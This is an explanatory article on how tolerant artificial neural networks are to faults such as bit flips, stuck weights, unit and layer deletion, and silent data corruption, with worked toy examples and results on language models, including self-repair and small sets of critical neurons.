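# Damage tolerance in artificial neural networks, and whether tolerant designs can be found by search

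## What counts as damage, and how is tolerance measured?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many small calculations. Training sets the stored numbers used in those calculations. A fault occurs when one part of the network deviates from its intended value, whether permanently or temporarily. Damage tolerance is the degree to which the output stays correct despite faults.

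Researchers took up damage tolerance partly because brains seem to have it. In *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) make the usual argument that because nerve cells die without any apparent loss of function in the brain as a whole, a machine built on similar lines might survive losses too. Unreliable hardware gave a more practical reason. Kulakov and colleagues give the example of the K computer, a supercomputer with 705,024 processor cores. Even if each component runs for a million hours between failures, something in the machine fails about every hour and a half. Torres-Huitzil and Girau (2017), in *Fault and Error Tolerance in Neural Networks*, add that semiconductor technologies are becoming less reliable.

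Kulakov and colleagues found that early studies disagreed about whether neural networks tolerate damage. One author held that machines with so many components would need especially good components, while another removed units from a network without harming its performance. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories*, a study of Hopfield networks (an early design that recalls stored patterns), concluded that neural structures are not inherently tolerant. The networks' tolerance depended heavily on the assumed kind of fault and on the patterns they stored.

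### A network small enough to compute by hand

A unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. The network below has two inputs (2 and 1), a layer of three units (A, B and C) and one output unit that adds up what the three send it. In this network, a unit whose sum is negative passes on zero instead.

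| Unit | Weights on the inputs | Activation | Weight to the output | Contribution | Output without this unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 and −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | −1 and 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4.5 |

The intact output is 3 + 1.5 − 1 = 3.5. Suppose that any output above 1 means "yes". Removing B lowers the output to 2 and removing C raises it to 4.5, so the answer is still "yes" in both cases. Removing A lowers it to 0.5, which changes the answer to "no". The effect of losing a third of the layer's units therefore depends on which unit is removed.

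Whether losing B counts as an error depends on the task. *FTT-NAS* (2020), which searches by computer for fault-tolerant network layouts, counts a fault as a functional error only if it changes the network's top-ranked answer. By that standard, losing B is harmless. But if the output were a drug dose, a drop from 3.5 to 2 would matter a good deal.

### Fault models

A fault model specifies which parts fail, how, and with what probability. In the simplest one, a unit's activation is stuck at zero. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) simulated this by multiplying activations by a random pattern of ones and zeros. It did the same to weights, where a zero is equivalent to cutting the connection.

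A weight can also stick at the highest or lowest value its memory can hold. Suppose the memory in the example covers −4 to 4. If the weight from C to the output sticks at zero, the output is 4.5 and the answer stays the same. If it sticks at −4, the output is 3 + 1.5 − 4 = 0.5 and the answer changes. FTT-NAS includes weights stuck at their limits in its search, along with a random bias on activations.

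Computers store each number as a row of bits, and the effect of flipping a bit, which turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, depends on its position. In float16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while flipping bit 14, the top bit of the exponent, gives 32,768. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected one flip per run into the intermediate results of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft language model, while it answered yes-or-no questions. Flips at bit 14 cut accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%, while flips at any other position left it at 80.46% or higher. Recovery also depended on the storage format. It was best with weights stored as integers, then float16, then float32, and worst with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that uses more of its bits for the exponent than float16 does.

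Noise is a different kind of damage, in which every weight shifts a little but no part fails completely. If each of the three output weights in the example shifts by up to 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.7, which is too little to change the answer.

Faults also differ in how long they last. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) traces permanent faults mostly to manufacturing defects, which hold a bit at 0 or 1, and transient faults to brief disturbances such as particle strikes and voltage problems. Intermittent faults come and go, usually at irregular intervals. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) injected permanent and transient faults into a circuit design for recognising handwritten digits and found that permanent faults caused more errors, because they corrupt every step of the computation instead of one. Bits stuck at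 1 did more harm than bits stuck at 0.

How long a fault lasts affects how an experiment has to be run. A damaged weight stays damaged from one input to the next, whereas each new input overwrites a damaged activation. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) therefore tested 500 patterns of weight faults on 1,000 images each, but drew a new pattern of activation faults for every image, 100,000 in all. Huang and colleagues saw the effect of this difference in code-writing, where a language model reuses its weights for every word it adds. Across three models, average accuracy on one coding test was 42.43% without faults. When a fault occurred while the model was reading the prompt, accuracy fell to 40.18% for a flip in an activation and 38.23% for a flip in a weight.

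Most such studies damage a network that has finished training. Kulakov and colleagues distinguish this "operational" tolerance from "learning" tolerance, which concerns faults during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) studied the second kind of fault by intermittently corrupting selected processor instructions while language models were training. It used higher fault rates than operators of large training systems have reported, so its results are stress tests rather than forecasts.

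### Random damage, targeted damage and altered inputs

Damage can be random, or it can be targeted at the parts that matter most. In the small network, removing one unit at random gives the wrong answer one time in three, but someone who knows the table can remove A and get the wrong answer every time. A success rate under random damage does not measure tolerance to targeted damage, so *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* put adversarial faults outside its scope.

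Random and targeted faults can be physically the same but differ in how the bits are chosen. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) allow faults in the same stored weight bits throughout and vary only the attacker's knowledge. An attacker with no knowledge flips bits at random, so this case also covers faults caused by cosmic rays and unstable voltage. An attacker with access to the weights and their gradients (how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the error) can search for the most damaging bits.

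Altered inputs are separate from damage because they leave the network intact, whether a photograph is blurred or somebody has subtly changed it to cause a mistake. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* that hardware faults can affect the weights, the activations and the arithmetic. Kulakov and colleagues reserve "robust" for systems that cope with bad inputs and "fault-tolerant" for those that cope with internal damage.

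Making a network better at handling altered inputs can even make it less tolerant of internal damage. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a small image network on handwritten digits, then trained it further on digits altered to mislead it. The extra training made the network better at handling altered digits but worse at tolerating weights stuck at zero. The difference in tolerance became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights had failed. This was one small network on an easy task, but it shows that good results on altered inputs cannot replace a test of internal damage.

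### Ablation: removing a part to see what it did

Researchers who study how networks work also disable parts on purpose, a practice called ablation, to learn what each part contributes. The result depends on what replaces the part's activation. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of inputs, and counterfactual ablation with the same part's activation on a closely matched input that lacks only the detail under study.

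In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) had GPT-2-small, an early language model, complete sentences that lack a final name. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop together and Mary hands an apple to somebody, the model fills in "John". The matched input is the same sentence with other names.

In the small network, zero ablation of A gives 0.5, which means no. If A's average is 2, mean ablation gives 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, which means yes. So A looks essential under zero ablation but dispensable under mean ablation.

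Either replacement may not fit the rest of the network. B and C have activations of 3 and 1 only when the inputs are 2 and 1, and those inputs always give A an activation of 3. If A is set to 0 or 2 instead, the next layer receives a combination that no input could have produced. The mean may also be a value that the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is always either 0 or 10 can have a mean of 5. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral either.

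Li and Janson distinguish two effects that ordinary ablation combines. "Deletion" is the loss of information the ablated part was carrying. "Spoofing" is the insertion of false or contradictory information, which can push later activations into states the network was not trained to handle. To reduce spoofing, they search for the replacement constant that does the least harm, a method they call optimal ablation. For the median component on the names task, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. All three methods delete the same information, so by this reckoning most of the harm from zero ablation is due to spoofing.

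Mean ablation is milder than zero ablation, the other common method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation keeps activations closer to their usual range and removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that its search for a small working sub-network had to keep more components under zero ablation.

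Counterfactual ablation reduces the mismatch further because the substituted activation comes from a real, similar input, but it can leave some useful information in place. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours a related method, resample ablation, which takes activations from another input chosen at random. No substitute is entirely safe. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which is sometimes harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) aims to build test cases in which the harmful interventions are known in advance.

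The choice is simpler for hardware damage. A dead unit sends zero, and the disruption this causes downstream is part of the damage. Zero ablation therefore simulates the failure accurately, even though it is a poor measure of how much information the unit carried.

### Measures of tolerance

The most common measure is a curve of accuracy against fault rate, the share of parts that have failed. A gradual fall in accuracy as the fault rate rises is called graceful degradation. Kulakov and colleagues warn that a network may perform well up to some fault rate and then fail abruptly, so accuracy at a single fault rate is weak evidence of tolerance.

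An average can also hide large differences between runs. In Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment, the network with the extra training scored 98.35% with no faults and 11.80% with 80% of its weights stuck at zero, which is close to guessing among ten digits. With 40% stuck, the mean was 70.41%, with a standard deviation of 31.10 points over five runs. They attribute the spread to which weights failed, but each run also started from different random weights, which may account for some of it.

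For language models, researchers often report perplexity, where lower is better. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If it gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as for an even choice among four options.

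Liu and Chen ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which each eligible weight bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping. In most trials, perplexity stayed near its normal level. In 26 trials it rose above 100, which they treat as catastrophic, and the highest value was 6,442. In these results, the share of catastrophic trials is more useful to an engineer than the mean perplexity.

A stricter standard is complete fault tolerance, where no fault included in the fault model changes the required output. On its one input, the small network is completely tolerant if only B or C can fall silent, one at a time, but not if A can too. Partial tolerance allows performance to fall by a limited amount. Probabilistic versions require the output to stay within a margin with a stated probability.

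A claim that a network "survives 5% faults" leaves open what is faulty, how it fails, and how much error is acceptable. For example, an output unit might add up 20 activations of 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1, and answer yes if the sum is above 1. Five percent of the weights is one weight. If that weight is stuck at zero, the sum falls from 2 to 1.9 and the answer is still yes, but a weight stuck at −2 lowers the sum to −0.1 and changes the answer to no. Even the stuck-at-zero fault causes a failure if the task is to report the sum to within 0.05. If the 5% refers to bits, and each weight has eight bits, then eight of the 160 bits are wrong, which could damage up to eight weights, or 40% of them.

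Huang and colleagues found the same dependence on the task in working language models. On yes-or-no questions, a flip in an activation while the model produced its first token cut average accuracy from 83.71% to 79.47%. A later flip made no difference, because the model had already answered. In code-writing, later flips still lowered the score slightly, from 42.43% to 41.99%. On a test in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, the faults had little measurable effect, but the undamaged models already scored close to chance. Huang and colleagues treat such results as meaningful only where the undamaged model does reasonably well.

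## How well do ordinary trained networks survive random damage?

Ordinary training rewards a network for correct answers, not for working after parts fail, so any damage tolerance is a by-product. Many researchers assumed that damage to components does not substantially affect what any neural network computes. In *The Devil and the Network* (1990), Biswas and Venkatesh called this assumption a "folk theorem" and noted that it cannot be true in general, because a network might depend on a single critical unit, a "grandmother cell", whose loss would make the network fail.

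### Cutting connections at random

Biswas and Venkatesh then proved a version of the claim for one kind of network, an associative memory. It has n units, each in the state +1 or −1, and every unit feeds its state to the others. The network stores patterns of states and returns to a stored pattern when it starts from a slightly wrong copy. The weight between two units is the product of their states in each stored pattern, summed over all the patterns.

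An imaginary devil now cuts connections at random, sparing each one with probability p. For large n, the number of random patterns that the network can hold is about

(1 − 2ρ)² × pn / (2 ln(pn²)),

where ρ is the fraction of a pattern that can be wrong at the start and that the network still corrects in one step. The proof covers the limit of ever larger networks, but putting in n = 10,000 and ρ = 0 gives an idea of the scale. The intact network holds about 271 patterns, a network with half its connections about 141, and a network with a tenth of them about 31. Capacity falls roughly in line with the number of connections left, which is graceful degradation. It collapses only when each unit keeps fewer than about ln n connections, or nine out of 10,000.

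By the same figures, a network that stores 100 patterns can lose half its connections and still hold them all, while one that stores 250 is within its limit when intact but far over it after the same damage. In this model, tolerance comes from spare capacity. Kulakov and colleagues found the same idea elsewhere in the early literature, along with a report that associative memories of this type tolerate losses of up to 40%. They also found the objection that a network may use all its resources to balance accuracy against speed, in which case its extra units are not a reserve.

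### Piuri's objection

Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that neural networks are not intrinsically fault tolerant. He studied layered networks like the three-unit example in the previous section and judged them by the standard of complete tolerance. His error model lists four places where a unit can go wrong: an incoming signal, a weight (or the multiplication by it), the sum, and the function that turns the sum into an activation. An error in the activation function reaches the next layer as a wrong incoming signal, so he treated these two kinds of error as equivalent.

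Some errors barely change a unit's output, because Piuri's units pass their sum through an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and +1. An error that lowers the sum by 1 reduces the activation only from 0.995 to 0.987 if the correct sum is 6, but from 0.245 to −0.245 if the correct sum is 0.5. A designer could train the network so that every unit works on the flat part of the curve, but Piuri argued that this takes longer training and more precise weights, and still cannot guarantee that every error stays within bounds.

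He also asked whether the surviving weights could make up for a dead unit. The simplest way is to cut the dead unit's outgoing connections and adjust the surviving weights until every unit in the next layer receives the same sum as before. Each kind of input adds a condition the new weights must meet, but the number of weights stays the same. Suppose unit A in the three-unit network dies, and a designer adds b to the output weight of B and c to the output weight of C. Before it died, A contributed 3 to the output for each of the inputs below.

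| Inputs | Activation of B | Activation of C | Condition for restoring the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 3b + c = 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 5 | 5c = 3 |
| 3 and 0 | 6 | 0 | 6b = 3 |

The first two conditions give b = 0.8 and c = 0.6. The third requires b = 0.5, so no choice of weights restores all three outputs. Another surviving unit would add a weight to adjust, and the problem might then have a solution.

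Weights in later layers might also compensate, but the equations become too hard to solve for all but very simple networks, so Piuri turned to simulation. He trained networks to sort patterns into six classes, ranging from the smallest network that could do the task to one about twice that size. Errors in one or a few weights had very little effect. A single unit with a wrong output caused large classification errors, and faulty units in the output layer were the most critical. Retraining the network with the fault in place masked the weight errors almost completely, but the unit errors only partly. Extra units did not reliably help, since in some simulations the error rose again in the largest networks.

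These results conflict less with the theorem than they seem to. In both, scattered damage to connections had only mild effects. The serious harm in Piuri's simulations came from whole units sending wrong values in networks with little spare capacity. That refutes the idea that every neural network is automatically damage tolerant, but it gives little evidence of how a much larger network responds to random losses.

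### Deleting units from larger networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). Their networks were much larger than Piuri's, though small by current standards. They trained three image classifiers: a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet (a large photograph collection). In some training runs they shuffled a fraction of the labels. Shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual images.

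They then set units to zero in ten different random orders and tracked accuracy on the training images. In the two photograph networks, each unit was a whole feature map, the output of one pattern detector across the entire image, and they deleted these only from the last three layers. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels, though a larger share of shuffled labels did not always lead to an earlier loss.

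Shuffled labels are artificial, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same layout on the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images survived more deletions than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks, covering 96 combinations of training settings, ranking the networks by tolerance of deletion gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on new images, with a rank correlation of 0.914. Choosing the settings by tolerance alone, with no test images, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average.

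Morcos and colleagues argued that a memorising network has more to store and so uses more of its capacity, which makes a random deletion more likely to hit something it needs. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), DeepMind's plain-language account, adds that networks which generalise well "can definitely still be broken".

A follow-up study, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), confirmed that removing one unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy, but found that it significantly reduces accuracy on a subset of the classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, accuracy on one class could fall from 80% to zero while overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found damage concentrated in particular classes, while accuracy on some others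 rose. It attributed the network's remaining robustness to features that several units represent at once.

On easy tasks, such overlap can keep a network working after heavy damage. *Locally Connected Spiking Neural Networks for Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2019) tested a network whose units communicate by brief pulses. With 90% of its output units deleted at random, it still recognised just under 80% of handwritten digits.

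The most recent of these experiments separates tolerance from generalisation. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and, in the others, equalised the size of the training signal that each unit in the first hidden layer received. Both kinds learned the same method of addition. The ordinary networks got 99.8% of new sums right and the equalised ones 97.6%.

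The ordinary networks relied on fewer units than the equalised ones. Sager and colleagues measured this with an effective number of units, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is the overall strength of a unit's outgoing weights. For the three-unit network in the previous section, where the strengths are 1, 0.5 and 1, this gives 2.5² / 2.25, or about 2.8. The effective number was about 154 out of 256 in the ordinary networks, where about 84 units were nearly unused, and about 254 in the equalised networks. The equalised networks were slightly less accurate when intact, but they kept their accuracy better when units were missing at random.

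This result complicates the idea that spare capacity makes a network tolerant, because the ordinary networks had dozens of idle units and still survived damage less well. A fault in an idle unit does no harm, but idle units don't replace working ones that fail. Making the layer eight times as wide, with 2,048 units, only about doubled the number that ordinary training used, to the equivalent of 332. The result also limits the explanation that Morcos and colleagues gave, because here the networks that used more of their units were more tolerant. Modular addition is a toy task, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to large models. Still, the experiment shows that two networks can have the same layout, use the same method and be almost equally accurate, yet differ in how well they survive random damage.

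### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Large language models can lose much bigger pieces. Almost all of them are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part called an MLP, which works on each token separately. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. A layer reads this list and adds its own contribution to it. If x is the list and c is the contribution of layer i, then

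xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ.

The residual connection is the path that carries xᵢ unchanged around the layer, so that the layer's output is added to its input instead of replacing it. If a layer outputs only zeros, the next layer still receives everything from the earlier layers, whereas without the connection it would receive only zeros. Suppose one number in the list starts at 10 and three layers add 2, −1 and 3, for a total of 14. Without the second layer, the total is 15 if the third layer still adds 3, though in practice the third layer's contribution will change somewhat because its input has changed. Deleting or reordering layers has less effect when the layers depend less on one another.

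*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts a 2016 study in which image networks with residual connections survived the deletion of layers, while networks without them did not. Repeating the test in a transformer gave a similar result. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are older open models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, and compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model on a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

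The first layer was again the exception. Deleting or swapping it ruined the model's output, spreading the probability over many possible tokens. Lad and colleagues think this layer finishes converting tokens into a form the rest of the network can use. A fault that silences one random layer of a 24-layer model therefore has a one in 24 chance of doing this damage. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful as losing the first in the Pythia models, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions after the same swap.

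GPT-2 was generally more tolerant than Pythia. Lad and colleagues offer two possible reasons, though the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributes. GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and probably encourages redundancy. GPT-2 models also have fewer parameters in each layer, so each deletion removed fewer.

Even a model that keeps 72% of its accuracy has lost enough for any user to notice. The test may also understate the damage, because it scores one token at a time on existing text. When a model writes its own text, a wrong token becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

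Losing scattered units within layers seems to do even less damage. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found that removing random units from language models caused only limited degradation, whereas removing a selected set of "keystone" neurons made the models collapse. Removing neurons one at a time can understate how much a model depends on them. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes models that degraded only mildly after losing any one of four critical neurons but failed completely after losing all four.

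### Self-repair

A model can keep running without a layer because of the residual connection, but the remaining layers also change what they do. *The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath and colleagues, reports this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. The paper measures a layer's importance in logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. An attention layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the leading token's score. If nothing else changed, removing the layer would lower the score by exactly that amount.

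In most cases the leading token's score fell by less than the damaged layer had directly contributed. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on unrelated prompts, attention layer 20 added more to the score than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score, lowered it less after the damage. Over 1,209 prompts, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers, where they were strongest. Early layers had almost no direct effect on the score, but removing one did a lot of damage because later layers depended on its output.

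Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such behaviour, but this model was trained without it, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that ordinary training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller parts and more varied text. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and they replaced one head's output at a time. Self-repair is the difference between the drop in the correct token's score expected from the head's direct effect and the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

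Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and erratic. The amount of self-repair for a single head varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, and the score rose above its original value. For some heads, they found no clear relation between the head's direct effect and the loss. An engineer therefore cannot count on a model to recover any fixed share of what it loses.

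Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before producing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything else grows. If S is the divisor before the damage and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

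With an original score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets nearly two-fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. This kind of repair is weak, because normalisation multiplies every token's score by the same factor and so cannot by itself put the correct token back in first place.

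Layers also adjust to each other in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The more the earlier layer contributes, the more the next one cancels. If the earlier layer stops contributing, there should be less to cancel, so the net loss should be smaller than the layer's own contribution suggests. This can be only part of the explanation for damage tolerance, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the behaviour in GPT-2, which was the more tolerant of the two families that Lad and colleagues tested.

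### Silent data corruption

Tolerance of layer deletion is poor evidence of tolerance of corrupted values. A deleted layer adds nothing to the computation, but failed hardware often keeps producing values that are wrong. The residual connection can then harm the model by carrying those errors forward to every later layer. The bit-flip experiments by Huang and colleagues, described in the previous section, showed how much can depend on a single high-order bit.

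Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns wrong results without warning. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most cases in large-scale training to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use. Training is a hard test of damage tolerance because a wrong result can change the weights, and the next step builds on the changed weights. The study found that the training loss, the error developers monitor during training, can stay close to normal while the weights drift away from their correct values, so a normal loss curve doesn't prove that a run is free of corruption.

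Other faults are easier to see. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* stress-tested models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused brief jumps in the loss, and others permanently changed the weights. Some produced a NaN, the code computers use for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is also a NaN, so it spreads through the calculation, and redundancy in the network cannot average it out. The researchers built a detector for suspicious weight updates and found that repeating the latest training step could effectively limit the harm.

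The damage from a fault also depends on where it occurs. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults while training two small language models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. Location mattered strongly in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions. Faults in the calculations that decide which earlier tokens to attend to permanently disrupted training. Location mattered much less in the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. The harm there depended mainly on the exponents of the numbers involved, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. Based on these findings, the paper's protection method recomputes the most sensitive attention steps, watches for abnormal growth in the residual stream and rescales the weight corrections. With this protection, training stayed close to a fault-free run, even under dense faults, and took 1.65% to 6.76% longer.

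## Can losing a few particular units cripple a large network?

Random damage is usually mild because most of the parts it hits matter little. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes a search for a small group of units whose loss ruins a language model. The researchers tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In six of them, including the largest, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, masking three units (holding their activations at zero) was enough. Other models required masking far more units. The paper's "neurons" are not the units that most researchers count as neurons.

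### How the search works

Nobody can test every possible group of units in a large model, so the search ranks the units first. The researchers gave each model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, then 100 copies of it with random noise added to the numbers that represent the tokens. A unit's score is the average change in its activation:

score = (1/K) Σ |a − aᵢ|,

where a is the activation on the clean passage, aᵢ the activation on noisy copy i, and K the number of copies. A unit that goes from 200 to 180 on one copy and to 230 on another scores 25. A unit that goes from 1 to 0.5 and 1.2 scores 0.35. Because the score uses absolute changes, it tends to favour units with large activations.

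The search then masks the top unit, the top two, and so on, until perplexity is at least ten times its original value. It only tries groups from the top of the ranking, so it could miss a smaller group that would also cripple the model. Half of the models reached this threshold with five or fewer units masked. The table shows some results on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Units masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
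|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.18 | 1.76 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Size doesn't predict the outcome. The smallest and the largest model each needed three units, while the two 32-billion-parameter models needed 28 and 45.

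The severity of the damage also varied. A model that guessed evenly among all its tokens would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, at most a few hundred thousand for these models, so a perplexity in the millions is worse than random guessing. After losing its seven units, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "What is the capital of France?" with a row of backslashes, and it scored zero on seven further tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. A perplexity of 101 is also bad, but it indicates much less severe damage.

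### Why the collapse is sudden

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, another model with three critical units, shows how abruptly a network can fail. Asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% after losing the first unit and 46% after losing the second. After it lost the third, the probability fell to 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher.

The paper's explanation is that the critical units can partly compensate for one another, so the model keeps working until all of them are gone. This resembles the self-repair described in the previous section. Suppose a network has two units, D and E, that each add 3 to the output, and any output above 2 means "yes". The intact output is 6. Losing either unit leaves 3, which still means "yes", but losing both leaves 0. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

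The researchers checked for this in two small Llama models by masking every combination of their four critical units. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had a perplexity of 17.92 before masking.

| Critical units masked | Lowest perplexity | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18.12 | 18.48 |
| Two | 18.98 | 19.68 |
| Three | 22.69 | 24.85 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 1,585,571 |

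The four losses, taken one at a time, raise perplexity by a total of 1.64. Losing all four together gives a perplexity about 81,000 times higher than the 19.56 expected if the effects added up. The larger model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, behaved similarly, although one group of three did noticeably more harm than the others, raising perplexity from 13.47 to 30.22.

A fairer measure averages a unit's effect over every order in which the units could fail. In the two-unit example, losing D changes nothing if D fails first but changes the answer if D fails second, so half the effect is attributed to D. This average is called the Shapley value, from game theory. Applied to the logarithm of perplexity in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it attributes about a quarter of the damage to each critical unit, whereas removing units one at a time attributes almost none to each. The drawback is that the number of combinations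 to test grows quickly, from 16 for four units to more than a million for 20.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes sudden collapse as universal, but its results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct don't fit that description well. Masking 45 units raised this model's perplexity about fourteenfold. The researchers also looked for a hundredfold rise but didn't find one within 1,000 units. By contrast, masking only three units in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity by 20 orders of magnitude.

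### What the paper counts as a neuron

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that Qwen2.5-72B has more than 1.1 billion neurons, which makes three of them seem negligible. The usual method is to count the hidden units of the MLPs, as Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) do in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 of these units each, or about 2.4 million in total. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* does not explain how it arrives at a figure more than 450 times as large.

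What the researchers masked matters more. An MLP first expands the numbers it reads from the residual stream into a longer list of hidden activations. A grid of weights, the down projection, then compresses this list back to the original length. In two models with 7-billion-parameter language parts, each MLP has 11,008 hidden activations and 4,096 outputs, according to *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026).

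Most of the critical "neurons" in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* belong to the down projection, and they appear to be its outputs. Masking an output stops the layer from adding anything to one number in the residual stream. In a model of the size Lu and colleagues studied, this has the same effect as setting 11,008 weights to zero. By contrast, losing a hidden unit removes that unit's contribution to all 4,096 outputs and leaves the other hidden units' contributions in place. The result for Qwen2.5-72B therefore doesn't mean that losing three of its 2.4 million hidden units would destroy it.

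### How one number can matter so much

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* credits Yu and colleagues (2025) with finding "super weights", single stored weights with an outsized influence, also in the down projection. It describes their effect as catastrophic in one place and as only a loss of accuracy in another. The two kinds of damage may overlap, since each weight in the down projection connects one hidden unit to one output. If three hidden units have activations of 500, 2 and 1, and their weights to one output are 0.6, 0.5 and −1, the output is 300 + 1 − 1 = 300. Setting the first weight to zero reduces the output to 0, as masking the output would.

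The same paper reports that Sun and colleagues (2024) found "massive activations", very large values that persist at fixed positions from layer to layer. The residual connection carries these values forward unless a later layer cancels them.

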